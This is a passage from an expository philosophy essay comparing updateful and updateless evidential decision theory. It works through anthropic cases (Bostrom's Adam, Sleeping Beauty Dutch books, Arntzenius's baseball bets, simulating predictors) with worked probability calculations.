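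Unlike in the earlier cases, the agent's credence now depends on what it decides. If it decides to give the $10 away, it has no reason to think the ticket would have more than a 1 per cent chance of winning. If it decides to buy, it becomes 91 per cent confident of winning, because it is then probably one of the copies, in which case the charity already has its $100. A CDT agent would not count this as a reason to buy. If it is a copy, the ticket has already won whatever it does now, and if it is the original, buying costs the charity $10 for an expected $1.

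### Adam and the wounded deer

An agent can get a similar effect by creating people who are nothing like itself. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and know that if they have a child they will be driven out of Eden and have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a reliable way of conceiving, and they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adam then rests and waits for the deer.

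His confidence comes from SSA with a reference class that contains every intelligent observer who will ever have lived. Suppose that this class has 2 members if the deer comes and 2 billion if it doesn't. Adam knows that he is Adam. SSA multiplies the prior probability of each world by the share of its observers who make this observation:

deer: 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

no deer: 9,999/10,000 × 1/2,000,000,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

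The first is about 100,000 times the second, so Adam should be 99.999 per cent confident that a deer will come.

The resolution has to be conditional for this to work. If Adam and Eve were going to have a child whatever happened, the 2 billion would appear in both lines and cancel out, leaving the probability of the deer appearing at 1 in 10,000. The 2 would cancel out in the same way if they were going to remain childless whatever happened.

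Suppose a morning's hunting is worth 0 to Adam, a deer at the door 1, and expulsion from Eden −1,000. The plan then has a conditional value of about 0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.99 and a prior value of about 0.0001 × 1 − 0.9999 × 1,000 ≈ −999.9. Updateful EDT uses the conditional value, so it recommends the plan. Bostrom describes a modern version in which a world government faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a probability of 90 per cent. The government resolves that, for each burst that occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived. With a multiplier of 1,000, a single burst's probability falls from 90 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories would recommend this plan if a burst would be bad enough.

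### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom argues that Adam is rational but mistaken. SSA gives Adam a reason to expect a deer, but it doesn't follow that a deer would come. An outside observer who knew the same facts but did not belong to the reference class would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. To determine what would have happened if Adam had made the resolution, Bostrom follows David Lewis's theory of conditionals and considers the possible world most like ours in which Adam makes it. That world shares our laws of nature, under which intentions don't cause deer to appear, so almost certainly no deer comes.

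Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use its conclusion, because he doesn't know, as we do, that many people were born after him. If he knew that, he would be certain that the plan was going to fail, since he has descendants only if no deer comes. As far as he knows, we may never live, so he has no reason to adopt our beliefs.

Bostrom says that Adam's resolution is only an indication that the deer will come and doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. He also thinks it unfair to judge SSA by how well the first two people in history do by following it. Suppose that a hundred prisoners are in separate cells, and that ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. If each prisoner follows SSA and bets that his own cell is blue, ninety win. Adam is unlucky in the same way as the ten who lose.

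This shows that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has psychic powers, but it doesn't help an evidential agent, who considers what his act indicates whether or not the act causes it. Adam can't use the tickle defence either, because it requires him to know beforehand whatever makes his act a sign of the outcome. His resolution is evidence about whether the deer will come because it determines how many people will live if no deer comes, and he can't take this into account before he has decided.

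Bostrom still finds the remaining consequences of SSA with a universal reference class counterintuitive, so he proposes a more general theory in which the reference class can vary with the situation. Under this theory, Adam need not regard himself as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. The theory also permits the universal class, and Bostrom says he has no further argument against someone who accepts that class's consequences.

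### Which belief rule does each case need?

All three cases fit one formula. Let k_w be the factor by which the agent's belief rule multiplies the prior probability of world w, such as N_w(o) under SIA. Then

conditional value of π = Σ_w P(w | π) × k_w × U(w) / Σ_w P(w | π) × k_w

U(w) appears once for each world, so payoffs aren't multiplied by the number of copies. But π affects k_w, so an agent can improve the average by changing the weights without changing the payoffs. The buyer of the ticket increases k_w in the good worlds by filling them with copies that share its observation. Adam reduces k_w in the bad worlds by filling them with people who don't share his observation. The driver affects the weights without trying to, because the paths that get past the first exit have twice the weight of the path that doesn't.

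| | SIA | SSA, minimal class | SSA, wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver continues with probability | 0.53 | 2/3 | between 0.53 and 2/3 |
| Buyer's credence that the ticket wins | 91% | 1% | up to about 91%, if there are many other observers |
| Adam's credence that the deer comes | 0.01% | 0.01% | over 99.99%, if there are few other observers |

SIA protects Adam because exactly one person observes that he is Adam, whether or not the deer comes. His descendants don't make that observation, so they don't affect SIA's factor.

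Wide-class SSA has trouble with both of the last two cases, and adding bystanders to the reference class removes one problem but creates the other. If the buyer and its copies were the only observers, every observer would be in the same state of mind whether the ticket won or lost, so the factor would be 1 in both worlds and the scheme would fail. With a million bystanders, the factor is about a thousand times greater if the ticket wins, and the scheme works almost exactly as it does under SIA. Adam's plan works only if there are few bystanders. If a trillion other people existed anyway, 2 billion descendants would hardly change his share of the total, and his credence in the deer would stay close to 1 in 10,000.

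Minimal-reference-class SSA avoids the error in all three cases, because someone makes the agent's observation in every world that its policy allows. However, the commenter who devised buy and copy later claimed that a related scheme, which combines the copying with a Dutch book, works against EDT agents that use SSA. The same discussion cites Conitzer's Dutch book against such agents, and his example with white and black rooms suggests how the combination could work.

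Suppose the agent first draws a random number from 1 to 1,001 and looks at it. Its policy is to buy the ticket whatever the number is. If the ticket wins, the agent gives away the $100 and makes 1,000 copies of itself in its earlier state of mind, except that each copy sees a different one of the remaining numbers.

Say the agent sees a 7. If the ticket wins, someone is certain to see a 7. If it loses, only the original agent ever looks at a number, and the chance that it is a 7 is 1 in 1,001. Minimal-reference-class SSA removes the worlds in which nobody sees a 7, and these are nearly all of the losing worlds. The probability of winning becomes

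0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,001) ≈ 0.91

This is the same figure as under SIA in the original scheme, and the agent buys the ticket. The loss comes from the excluded worlds, where the agent saw another number, bought the ticket anyway and won nothing.

As in Conitzer's Dutch book, the agent must take its choice on seeing a 7 as evidence of what it would choose on seeing any other number. If it took the choice as evidence only of what it does on seeing a 7, buying would change the outcome only in the worlds where the original agent drew the 7. In those worlds the ticket is worth $1 to the charity, so the agent would give the $10 directly.

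## Is the agent that conditions making a mistake?

The agents in these cases choose badly if we judge their options by prior value. The buyer of the lottery ticket gives up $10 for $1, and Beauty accepts a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But each of them calculates the conditional values correctly and picks the option with the highest one. Whether they make a mistake depends on which quantity they should be calculating.

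Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. The average blood pressure of a hospital's patients is a biased estimate of the average in the surrounding town, but it is exactly right if the estimand is the average among the patients. Similarly, C is a biased estimate of V but an exact answer to the question "how will I fare, given that I am here?" Anyone who accuses the agent of selection bias assumes that it should be estimating V, which defenders of updating deny.

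### Changes of mind that the agent can foresee

For any one policy, the two quantities agree on average. If the agent is sure to make exactly one of several observations, then

V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × Cₒ(π)

where Cₒ(π) is the policy's value conditional on observation o. The conflict arises when the agent compares policies, because once it has observed o it looks only at the values of Cₒ.

Arntzenius (2007) turns this into an objection to EDT in *No Regrets*. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time foresaw that she would take A alone, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so Mary types "A" into a computer. Before anyone reads her instruction, she sees what is in the boxes, but she is no longer certain what she typed.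 Whatever she sees, she hopes that she typed "both", because the two boxes together hold $1 more than A alone.

Mary could have foreseen this change of mind. If she had thought herself equally likely to type either answer, she would have given the $10 a probability of one half. She would then have expected her later self to value A alone at 5 on average and both boxes at 6, even though she herself valued A alone at 9 and both boxes at 2.

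Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent's desires should not change in a foreseeable direction merely because she learns something. He asks us to imagine a friend who has our goals, started with our beliefs, and has since learned more, but is allowed to tell us only what to do. He argues that we should surely take this friend's advice, and that a better-informed later self is in the same position as the friend.

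This argument shows that Mary's earlier and later selves disagree, but not which of them is mistaken. Arntzenius sides with the later self and concludes that Mary should have wanted both boxes all along, as CDT recommends. Someone who takes V as the estimand sides with the earlier self. Arntzenius says that people who take only one box when they can see the contents of both are insane, and that their greater wealth is no argument for insanity. So some critics of updateful EDT also reject V.

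### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius's best-known case against EDT is a bet on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees gains her 1 if they win and loses her 2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains her 2 if they win and loses her 1 if they don't. Just before she bets, an oracle that foresees both her choice and the result tells her whether she will win her bet.

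If Mary hears that she will win her bet, backing the Red Sox brings her 2 and backing the Yankees only 1. If she hears that she will lose, backing the Red Sox costs her 1 and backing the Yankees costs her 2. She therefore backs the Red Sox either way if she follows EDT.

| Policy | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| always back the Yankees | +1, in 90% of games | −2, in 10% of games | +0.7 |
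| always back the Red Sox | +2, in 10% of games | −1, in 90% of games | −0.7 |

The Red Sox look better in both of the middle columns and worse in the last. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it comes from the different values of p. When the observation is "you will win", the Yankees policy's prior value is higher by 1.4, which the earlier identity splits into 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.9, 0.1 × (−2 + 1) = −0.1, and 0.8 × (2 + 1) = 2.4. The last term reflects how much more often someone who backs the Yankees hears good news, and an agent that has already heard the news ignores this term.

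Before the oracle makes its announcement, Mary's bet gives her no evidence about the game. The announcement depends on both the bet and the game, so once she has heard it, she can infer the result from her bet. Similarly, the result of one coin toss is no evidence about the result of another, but someone who is told that the two match can infer the second from the first.

Mary has two other policies, but under each of them there are games in which the oracle can't make a true announcement. If she backed the Yankees on hearing "win" and the Red Sox on hearing "lose", both announcements would be false whenever the Red Sox were going to win. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) retells the case as a ten-game series in which people with such dispositions may not bet. Over the ten games, an agent who always backs the Yankees has an expected gain of $7, and one who always backs the Red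 Sox has an expected loss of $7.

Arntzenius presents the case as a win for CDT, which keeps the probability of a Yankees victory at 90 per cent and backs them every time. For this he assumes that the CDT bettor has no opinion about which bet she will make. If she were sure she would back the Yankees and heard "you will lose", she would infer that the Red Sox were about to win and want to back them instead. Updateless EDT needs no such assumption. It compares the expected values of the two bets, 0.7 and −0.7, before the oracle speaks, and sticks with the Yankees.

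### Which bets belong in the average?

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections on behalf of EDT. The title refers to the usual argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem: one-boxers end up rich, so if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Arntzenius's bets could turn this argument against EDT.

The first objection is that the example is subtly incoherent. It draws on Michael Dummett, who held that we cannot coherently believe we can bring about a past event if we can also find out whether it happened regardless of what we intend to do. The bets do put Mary in an odd position. Once she hears that she will win, she has to believe that whichever team she backs will win, although she knows that her bets don't affect the game.

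*Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a LessWrong post, makes a related complaint. If the Yankees are going to win, and Mary would back them on hearing "you will win", then the oracle can safely make that announcement. It does not follow that she would also win if she backed the Red Sox. This is a good reason for Mary to back the Yankees, but an evidential agent can't use it, because EDT uses the probability that she wins given the announcement and her bet, not what would happen if she bet differently. With an infallible oracle, that probability is 1 for either team.

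The problem remains even if the oracle sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever team Mary backs. If it tells her "you will win", the Red Sox bet is worth about 1.75 and the Yankees bet about 1.00. If it tells her "you will lose", they are worth about −1.00 and −1.75. EDT still recommends the Red Sox bet as long as the oracle's accuracy is above about 94.6 per cent. Mary can now defy the oracle without contradiction because it is sometimes wrong, so the oracle's infallibility can't be the source of any incoherence.

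Ahmed and Price's second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed developed this point in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about the book, explains that he thinks we should judge which option foreseeably does better on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Mary has always heard the oracle before she chooses. Among bettors who have heard that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among those who have heard that they will lose.

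This is correct about each group, but it answers Arntzenius only if we should compare Mary with people who have heard what she has heard, which amounts to choosing C as the estimand. The post makes much the same complaint that judging decision rules by expected payoff given the agent's evidence at the time already assumes EDT. Its writer, who favours two-boxing, would instead compare agents for whom everything outside their control is the same. In Newcomb's problem, these are one-boxers and two-boxers who face the same box contents, and the two-boxers always do better. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory would put everyone who enters the game into a single population. The writer admits to having no argument for any of these groupings that would persuade someone who didn't already accept the corresponding theory.

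Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game that avoids the worry about coherence because the agent learns only how a coin has landed. Chooser sees a fair coin land and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon has not seen the coin but has foreseen what Chooser would say on each result. Demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If Chooser says "Up" whatever the result, the word carries no information and Demon guesses at random.

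On heads, Chooser receives 400 for saying "Up" if Demon guesses wrong and 40 if Demon guesses right, but nothing for saying "Down", so everyone says "Up". The theories disagree about tails. If Chooser plans to say "Down" on tails, Demon works out the result from the announcement, and Chooser receives 44 on tails. If Chooser plans to say "Up" on tails, Chooser receives 28 or 40 on tails, depending on Demon's guess.

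| On tails | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say "Down" | 0.5 | 44 | 40 | 42 |
| say "Up" | 0.5 | 34 | 220 | 127 |

An EDT agent that has seen tails says "Down" because that earns 44, while "Up" earns 34. But if the agent says "Down" on tails, saying "Up" on heads reveals the result and earns 40 instead of an average of 220. As in counterfactual mugging, the two policies have the same p, and the loss comes entirely from R.

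One version of CDT recommends saying "Up", but Weatherson doesn't conclude that Chooser should do so. He thinks the better average from "Up" is partly a coincidence. If we replace the 400 with x, always saying "Up" has a prior value of (108 + x)/4, which exceeds 42 only if x exceeds 60. But x is a payoff on heads, and Chooser decides after seeing tails. Weatherson thinks x should then be irrelevant to a theory based only on the consequences of a choice. He therefore thinks that comparisons of long-run wealth can't count for or against EDT, and that evidentialists should stop using them against CDT. Someone who takes V as the estimand would say that x matters because Chooser's response to tails determines what Chooser gets on heads.

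### Paying for better news

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove him right, since other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to news.

Isaacs and Levinstein also don't base their argument on agents that avoid information. An EDT agent will pay $1 not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, much as it would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version. They find this troublesome but partly excusable, because the agent is protecting itself from a later choice that it now foresees as bad. In their central case, "Torture", the agent has no later choice to guard against.

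Captors toss a fair coin. On heads they will free John, and on tails they will torture him. Before he learns his fate, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round he sees a light, where red indicates tails and green indicates heads, and the light is right 90 per cent of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and John knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

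He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent confident of torture. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, so paying lowers his probability of torture, and EDT tells him to pay.

This conclusion depends on how John updates. Under minimal-reference-class SSA, he only rules out the worlds in which he never sees red, and his probability of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin toss, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so the rules for centred beliefs agree. If he sees a dim red light, the two policies compare like this:

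| On seeing red | Probability of seeing a dim red light | Torture if he sees one | Torture if he doesn't | Torture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.545 | 0.867 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| refuse | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Paying lowers the probability of torture both for a John who sees a dim red light and for one who doesn't, yet the overall probability stays at one half. Similarly, a school can raise the average exam result in both its top and bottom sets, without anyone learning more, by moving some middling pupils from the top set to the bottom. Rigging the device moves worlds from the group where John sees no dim red light to the group where he does. Half of the moved worlds contain torture, compared with 90 per cent of the group they join and 10 per cent of the group they leave.

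A 0.033 fall in the probability of torture is worth the money if John would pay more than about $61 to escape torture for certain, even if he ends up paying twice. But his captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him with a migraine sufferer. A biotech company warns her the day before each attack, and she could pay it extra to send false warnings too. A warning would then be less alarming, but she would have just as many migraines. They note that EDT doesn't recommend paying in her case, although if she received a warning, it would be good news to learn that she had paid in the past. But in John's case, paying now is evidence that he paid before.

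The case is harder to defend than Arntzenius's bets, because John gets nothing for his dollar whichever way the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein blame EDT itself. However, the last column of the table also uses evidential reasoning, since it gives the probability of torture conditional on each policy. That probability is 50 per cent either way, so an agent who follows updateless EDT keeps the dollar. Paying becomes attractive only after John conditions on the light.

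### The defence of conditioning

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* grants that managing the news in this way looks odd. But it groups such cases with the smoking lesion, where evidentialists have long been willing to accept odd-looking advice. It adds that an agent can commit itself in advance if it has the opportunity. Its main argument is about what an agent should do if it has made no commitment.

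Take Beauty and Briggs's bets, with a sweetener of $1. On Sunday she would commit herself to taking only the first bet if she could, because she can see that the whole set loses. Suppose she can't commit, takes the first bet, and wakes. If she accepts the waking bet, she will finish $2 down whatever the coin did. This sounds like a decisive reason to refuse. But if she refuses, she keeps only the Sunday bet, which pays 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails. As an EDT thirder, she now values that at

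1/3 × 17 − 2/3 × 14 ≈ −3.67

She accepts because a certain loss of $2 is better than an expected loss of $3.67, even though she knows that accepting completes a losing set of bets. Accepting would be a mistake from Sunday's standpoint, where refusing is worth $1.50. But she no longer has that standpoint, and the essay argues that she has no reason to choose as if she did.

One of the two replies the essay considers is that Beauty's behaviour is inconsistent. On this view, if she would have bound herself on Sunday to act as though she had not updated, then she doesn't really use her updated beliefs, and it is arbitrary to use them just because nobody offered her a commitment. The essay answers that Beauty can accept the second bet only if she has not bound herself, so she is applying the same rule to different sets of options. In both cases she can believe that tails is twice as likely as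 heads.

The other reply is that updatelessness is a basic norm, so an agent should do what is best by its prior. The essay concedes that it can't refute someone who accepts this norm as basic, but it finds no reason to adopt it, since the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. It also points out that Dutch books were meant to give a reason to reject updateful EDT, and that they give no further reason if they persuade only people who already think agents should choose by their priors.

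A critic may instead blame Beauty's thirder beliefs, since an EDT halfer avoids Briggs's losses. The essay objects to choosing beliefs because they avoid losses. A CDT agent avoids the same losses by being a thirder, so on this approach someone who switched theories on waking would have to change her credence in heads, although she had learned nothing about the coin. Someone undecided between the theories would have to set that credence by how much she trusted each. The essay finds no other subject on which beliefs about the world should depend on views about how to act.

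One commenter objects that SIA and EDT are two ways of allowing for Beauty's extra waking, so no one should use both, as the essay does. The commenter compares them to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but anyone who follows both adds red twice and won't get purple. The reply is that SIA concerns what to believe, EDT concerns what to do, and neither is an attempt to produce the right betting odds. The commenter's arithmetic is sound if the aim is to match V, but the essay's author rejects that aim.

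The essay also argues that halfing does not reliably match V. It cites Conitzer's Dutch book against the EDT halfer and adds its own case, in which ten people with no information that distinguishes them from one another close their eyes. On heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and on tails he puts one on everybody. He then offers each person in a red jacket a deal that pays $(1 + c) on heads and costs $1 on tails.

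Suppose each person cares only about her own money. Beforehand, accepting is worth ½ × 1/10 × (1 + c) − ½ × 1 to each of them, so they should accept only if c is more than 9. A person who finds herself in a red jacket and follows minimal-reference-class SSA still gives heads a probability of one half, because somebody was going to wear red either way. She accepts whenever c is above zero. If c is 5, she values the deal at +$2.50, although its prior value to her is −$0.20. A person who follows SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11 and accepts only if c is more than 9, the same threshold as beforehand.

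So halfing matches V when each agent counts what all its copies gain, but not when each counts only its own gain. A halfer who wanted to match V in every case would have to change her beliefs depending on how selfish she was. This is a reason against choosing a belief rule by its betting results, but not an objection to updateless EDT, which gets the prior value right in both cases without using any belief rule.

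### What does a sure loss prove?

A Dutch book is most persuasive when the agent accepts all the bets at once. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, values the same money inconsistently at a single moment. The books against Beauty spread the bets over time, and she gains centred information between one bet and the next.

A bookie can also make a certain profit from two friends. Suppose one thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and the other thinks it is 40 per cent likely. The first will pay 55 cents for the ticket on rain and the second will pay 55 cents for the ticket on no rain, so the bookie collects $1.10 and pays out $1. The friends lose money between them because they disagree, though neither is irrational. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defends "time-slice rationality",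 the view that norms of rationality apply to an agent at a moment and don't require her to agree with herself at other times. If he is right, Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday can disagree, as the two friends do, without either being irrational.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because friends with separate purses have no reason to coordinate, while Beauty pays for acting on both of her opinions and can work out on Sunday what she will think on Monday. Arntzenius finds it deeply worrying when an agent can foresee her own change of mind, even if nobody loses money. He imagines a customer who will pay 10 cents today to change an order from orange juice to coffee and 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. A sensible customer would see this coming and decline to pay today, but she would still foresee the switch.

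Briggs's Dutch book proves that an EDT thirder's choices on waking conflict with her own plans on Sunday. To conclude that she is irrational, we need a further premise, either that an agent's choices at different times must fit together or that V is the right measure at all of those times. An agent can also choose badly by V without facing a Dutch book. For example, someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging breaks even on both heads and tails, so refusing never produces a certain loss.

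### Does it matter that the agent could have bound itself?

Both sides accept that an evidential agent would often bind itself in advance if it could, and some philosophers think this excuses what it does when it can't. On this view, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He finds the principle in a 2004 article by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half as big as the last, and will have her expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. If she could bind herself to stop at some point, she would stay in Eden.

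The baseball bets are no problem for EDT under the Binding Principle, because an evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the oracle spoke, and would finish the ten-game series $7 ahead. The same goes for transparent Newcomb. The principle helps CDT less. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal agent couldn't affect it by binding itself later, so it would still take both boxes.

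Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He argues that giving an agent the power to bind itself adds options and so creates a different decision problem, and that a theory's good advice there doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one. We could excuse a theory if no theory could do better, but he describes one that does. Under "committal decision theory", an agent follows the strategy with the highest expected value by its initial beliefs and desires, whether or not it committed itself to that strategy. The evidential version is close to updateless EDT, and an agent that follows it bets on the Yankees without having to bind itself.

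Meacham also describes EDT's trouble without mentioning wealth, as a failure to be "self-recommending". A decision rule is self-recommending if, when we use it to choose among complete strategies for future decisions, it selects the strategy of following that rule. We shouldn't expect a rule to recommend itself to agents who foresee losing their memories, changing their desires or giving in to temptation. But EDT can fail to do so even for an agent who expects none of these things and will always update by conditionalization. Before the transparent boxes appear, EDT ranks the strategy of taking one box above the strategy of following EDT. Meacham counts this against the theory, though not decisively.

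Meacham's objection counts against one part of the case for conditioning. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that updateful agents are predictably exploitable, because they would commit themselves if they could. That defense does not help an agent that can't commit. The argument about Beauty on waking does not depend on the ability to commit. Its conclusion is that an agent with no commitment in place should accept the second bet, and Meacham can answer it only by defending the prior standpoint directly.

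### The premises that neither side can prove

Meacham considers an obvious challenge to committal decision theory, which asks why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. He replies that the question is unfair if "reasonable" means having the highest expected value by the agent's current beliefs, since that is the point in dispute. He adds that a committal agent doesn't waste what it has learned, because its strategy specifies what to do given each thing it might learn. He supports the theory by appealing to its intuitively correct advice in particular cases. People who think that Beauty should take the second bet don't share all of these intuitions.

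Neither side can prove its view. Defenders of prior value think that payoffs in worlds the agent has ruled out should still affect its choice. They can point out that the agent itself wanted those payoffs to count before it made its observation, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks the agent has since learned better. Their opponents think an agent should weigh only the possibilities that its evidence leaves open, and can point out that the other worlds don't exist. Defenders of prior value already accept this, and care about those worlds because the same policy would have operated there. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that comparing the wealth of different agents doesn't settle the dispute over CDT either.

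## Does the bias depend on how the problem is described?

Defenders of conditioning and defenders of prior value agree that C and V lead to different choices in these cases. Other writers think the difference comes from details that the usual descriptions leave open, such as how the predictor makes its forecast or whether the agent has copies elsewhere. If so, filling in the right details should make C and V lead to the same choice.

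We can test this by changing one detail at a time, but people may disagree about whether a change leaves the problem the same. A defender of V will say it does if every policy keeps its prior value. A defender of conditioning will also ask whether the agent knows the same things when it chooses, and a change can preserve the payoffs while removing some of that knowledge.

### A predictor that runs a simulation

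The usual description of transparent Newcomb doesn't specify how the predictor works. Suppose it simulates the agent looking at two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only box B, the predictor fills the real box B. Otherwise it leaves it empty. To keep its accuracy at 99 per cent, it randomly does the opposite one time in a hundred.

The simulated agent now always sees a full box B, so somebody sees a full box B whatever the agent's policy is. This means p is 1 for every policy, and minimal-reference-class SSA rules out no worlds. Suppose also that the agent cares about the money the real agent receives, and that it would take both boxes if it found B empty.

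| On seeing a full box | C without a simulation | C with a simulation | V in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B alone | 1,000,000 | 990,010 | 990,010 |
| take both | 1,001,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Updateful EDT now takes B alone. An agent that saw a full box and decided to take both would conclude that it was probably the simulated agent, and that the real one was about to find an empty box. The choice is the same under SIA, but the values change to about $995,000 for taking B alone and $20,800 for taking both, because a world in which the real box is full contains two observers of a full box, while a world in which it is empty contains one.

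The simulated agent has to care about the real agent's money. If it cared only about the money in front of it, real or simulated, it would take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

Counterfactual mugging changes in the same way. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega finds out whether the agent would pay by simulating it hearing that the coin landed tails. The real agent hears the request on tails and the simulated agent hears it on heads, so p is again 1. Under minimal-reference-class SSA, the conditional value of paying is

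0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

which is its prior value, and refusing is worth nothing. SIA gives the same result because each world contains one agent who hears the request. Similarly, the trading program in Soares and Fallenstein's case refuses to pay the researcher if she always predicts its response by simulating it reading her message.

Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that whenever someone simulates an agent to predict it, the agent should be unsure whether it is in the simulation. If it could tell, the simulation would be useless for predicting what it does in reality. Because the agent doesn't yet know its position in the problem, it reasons in what Treutlein calls a "more updateless" way.

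Each policy has the same prior value in the simulated version as in Nesov's problem, but the agent knows less. In Nesov's problem, Omega is honest and the agent knows that the coin came up tails. In the simulated version, somebody hears "tails" even when the coin has come up heads, so an agent that understands the arrangement should be only 50 per cent confident of tails. A defender of conditioning can therefore consistently refuse to pay in Nesov's problem and pay in the simulated version, because she objected to paying for the sake of a world she knew wasn't actual, and in the simulated version she doesn't know whether the coin came up heads.

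### When the simulation changes more than it should

Some simulations change the prior values. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at an *empty* box B, and fills the real one if the simulated agent takes B alone. An agent who sees a full box can be sure of being real, so updateful EDT takes both boxes. If the box is empty, the agent might be simulated, so updateful EDT takes only B, to get the real box filled. If the predictor makes no errors, the agent gets $1,001,000. This policy is also the best by prior value, but only because this is a different problem, in which the predictor's choice no longer depends on what the agent does on seeing a full box.

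The number of simulations matters too. One commenter on simulated muggings considers an Omega that asks for $101 on one side of the coin and pays only $100 on the other. Paying has a prior value of 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 100 = −$0.50, so the agent should refuse. Now suppose Omega runs two simulations instead of one on the side where it might reward the agent, and acts on the response of one of them, chosen at random.

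An agent that uses SIA gives that side twice the weight. If it follows EDT, it values paying at

1/3 × (−101) + 2/3 × 100 = 33

and pays. An EDT agent that uses minimal-reference-class SSA still gets −$0.50 and refuses. So does a CDT agent that uses SIA, because each simulated agent has only a half chance of deciding what Omega does. It values paying at 1/3 × (−101) + 2/3 × 50 ≈ −$0.33.

A simulation can remove the error of leaving worlds out but bring back that of counting copies twice. An EDT agent that uses SIA also has to know how many times Omega ran its program, even though that number doesn't affect what anyone receives.

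### Does the predictor have to contain an observer?

A predictor might rely on a questionnaire, a brain scan or the agent's DNA. It would then contain no simulated agent who sees a full box, so the argument from simulation would not apply.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should still think it might be the prediction, because an agent might identify with things based only on how they behave. If something will certainly act exactly as the agent does, the agent could treat it as an exact copy. This would extend the argument to any perfect predictor, but it would also have a surprising implication. Someone who filled in a questionnaire last week would have to take seriously the possibility that she is now a psychologist's conclusion about her.

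In a higher-stakes case known as "Bomb", an agent must take either the left box, which is free, or the right box, which costs $100. The agent can see a bomb in the left box. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put it there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that the agent should take the left box because the predictor ran a model of the agent's decision procedure, and the model reaches the same decision as the agent.

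This advice is easier to accept if the model is an observer that sees a bomb. Someone who sees the bomb and decides to take the left box is then almost certainly the model, and the real agent will find no bomb and save $100. But if the model computes an answer without experiencing anything, anyone who sees the bomb is real and will die by taking the left box. The prior values are the same in both cases. For an agent that conditions on its present observation, whether to take the left box therefore depends on whether a computation has experiences, or at least on whether the agent could be that computation.

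### Which predictors can simulations represent?

Whether or not a predictor really runs simulations, we can ask whether it behaves as if it did. Cooper and colleagues answer this for the dependence functions introduced earlier, which give another party's policy for each policy the agent might have. Their theorems are about CDT, and address when an agent that treats the other party as a set of simulations of itself, and then follows CDT with generalised thirding, can arrive at the policy with the highest prior value.

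Take the twin who cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³ when the agent cooperates with probability x. We can describe this twin as someone who simulates the agent three times, does what the majority of the simulations do with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. The chance that at least two of the three cooperate is 3x² − 2x³, and

5/6 × (3x² − 2x³) + 1/6 × (1 − 3x² + 2x³) = 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

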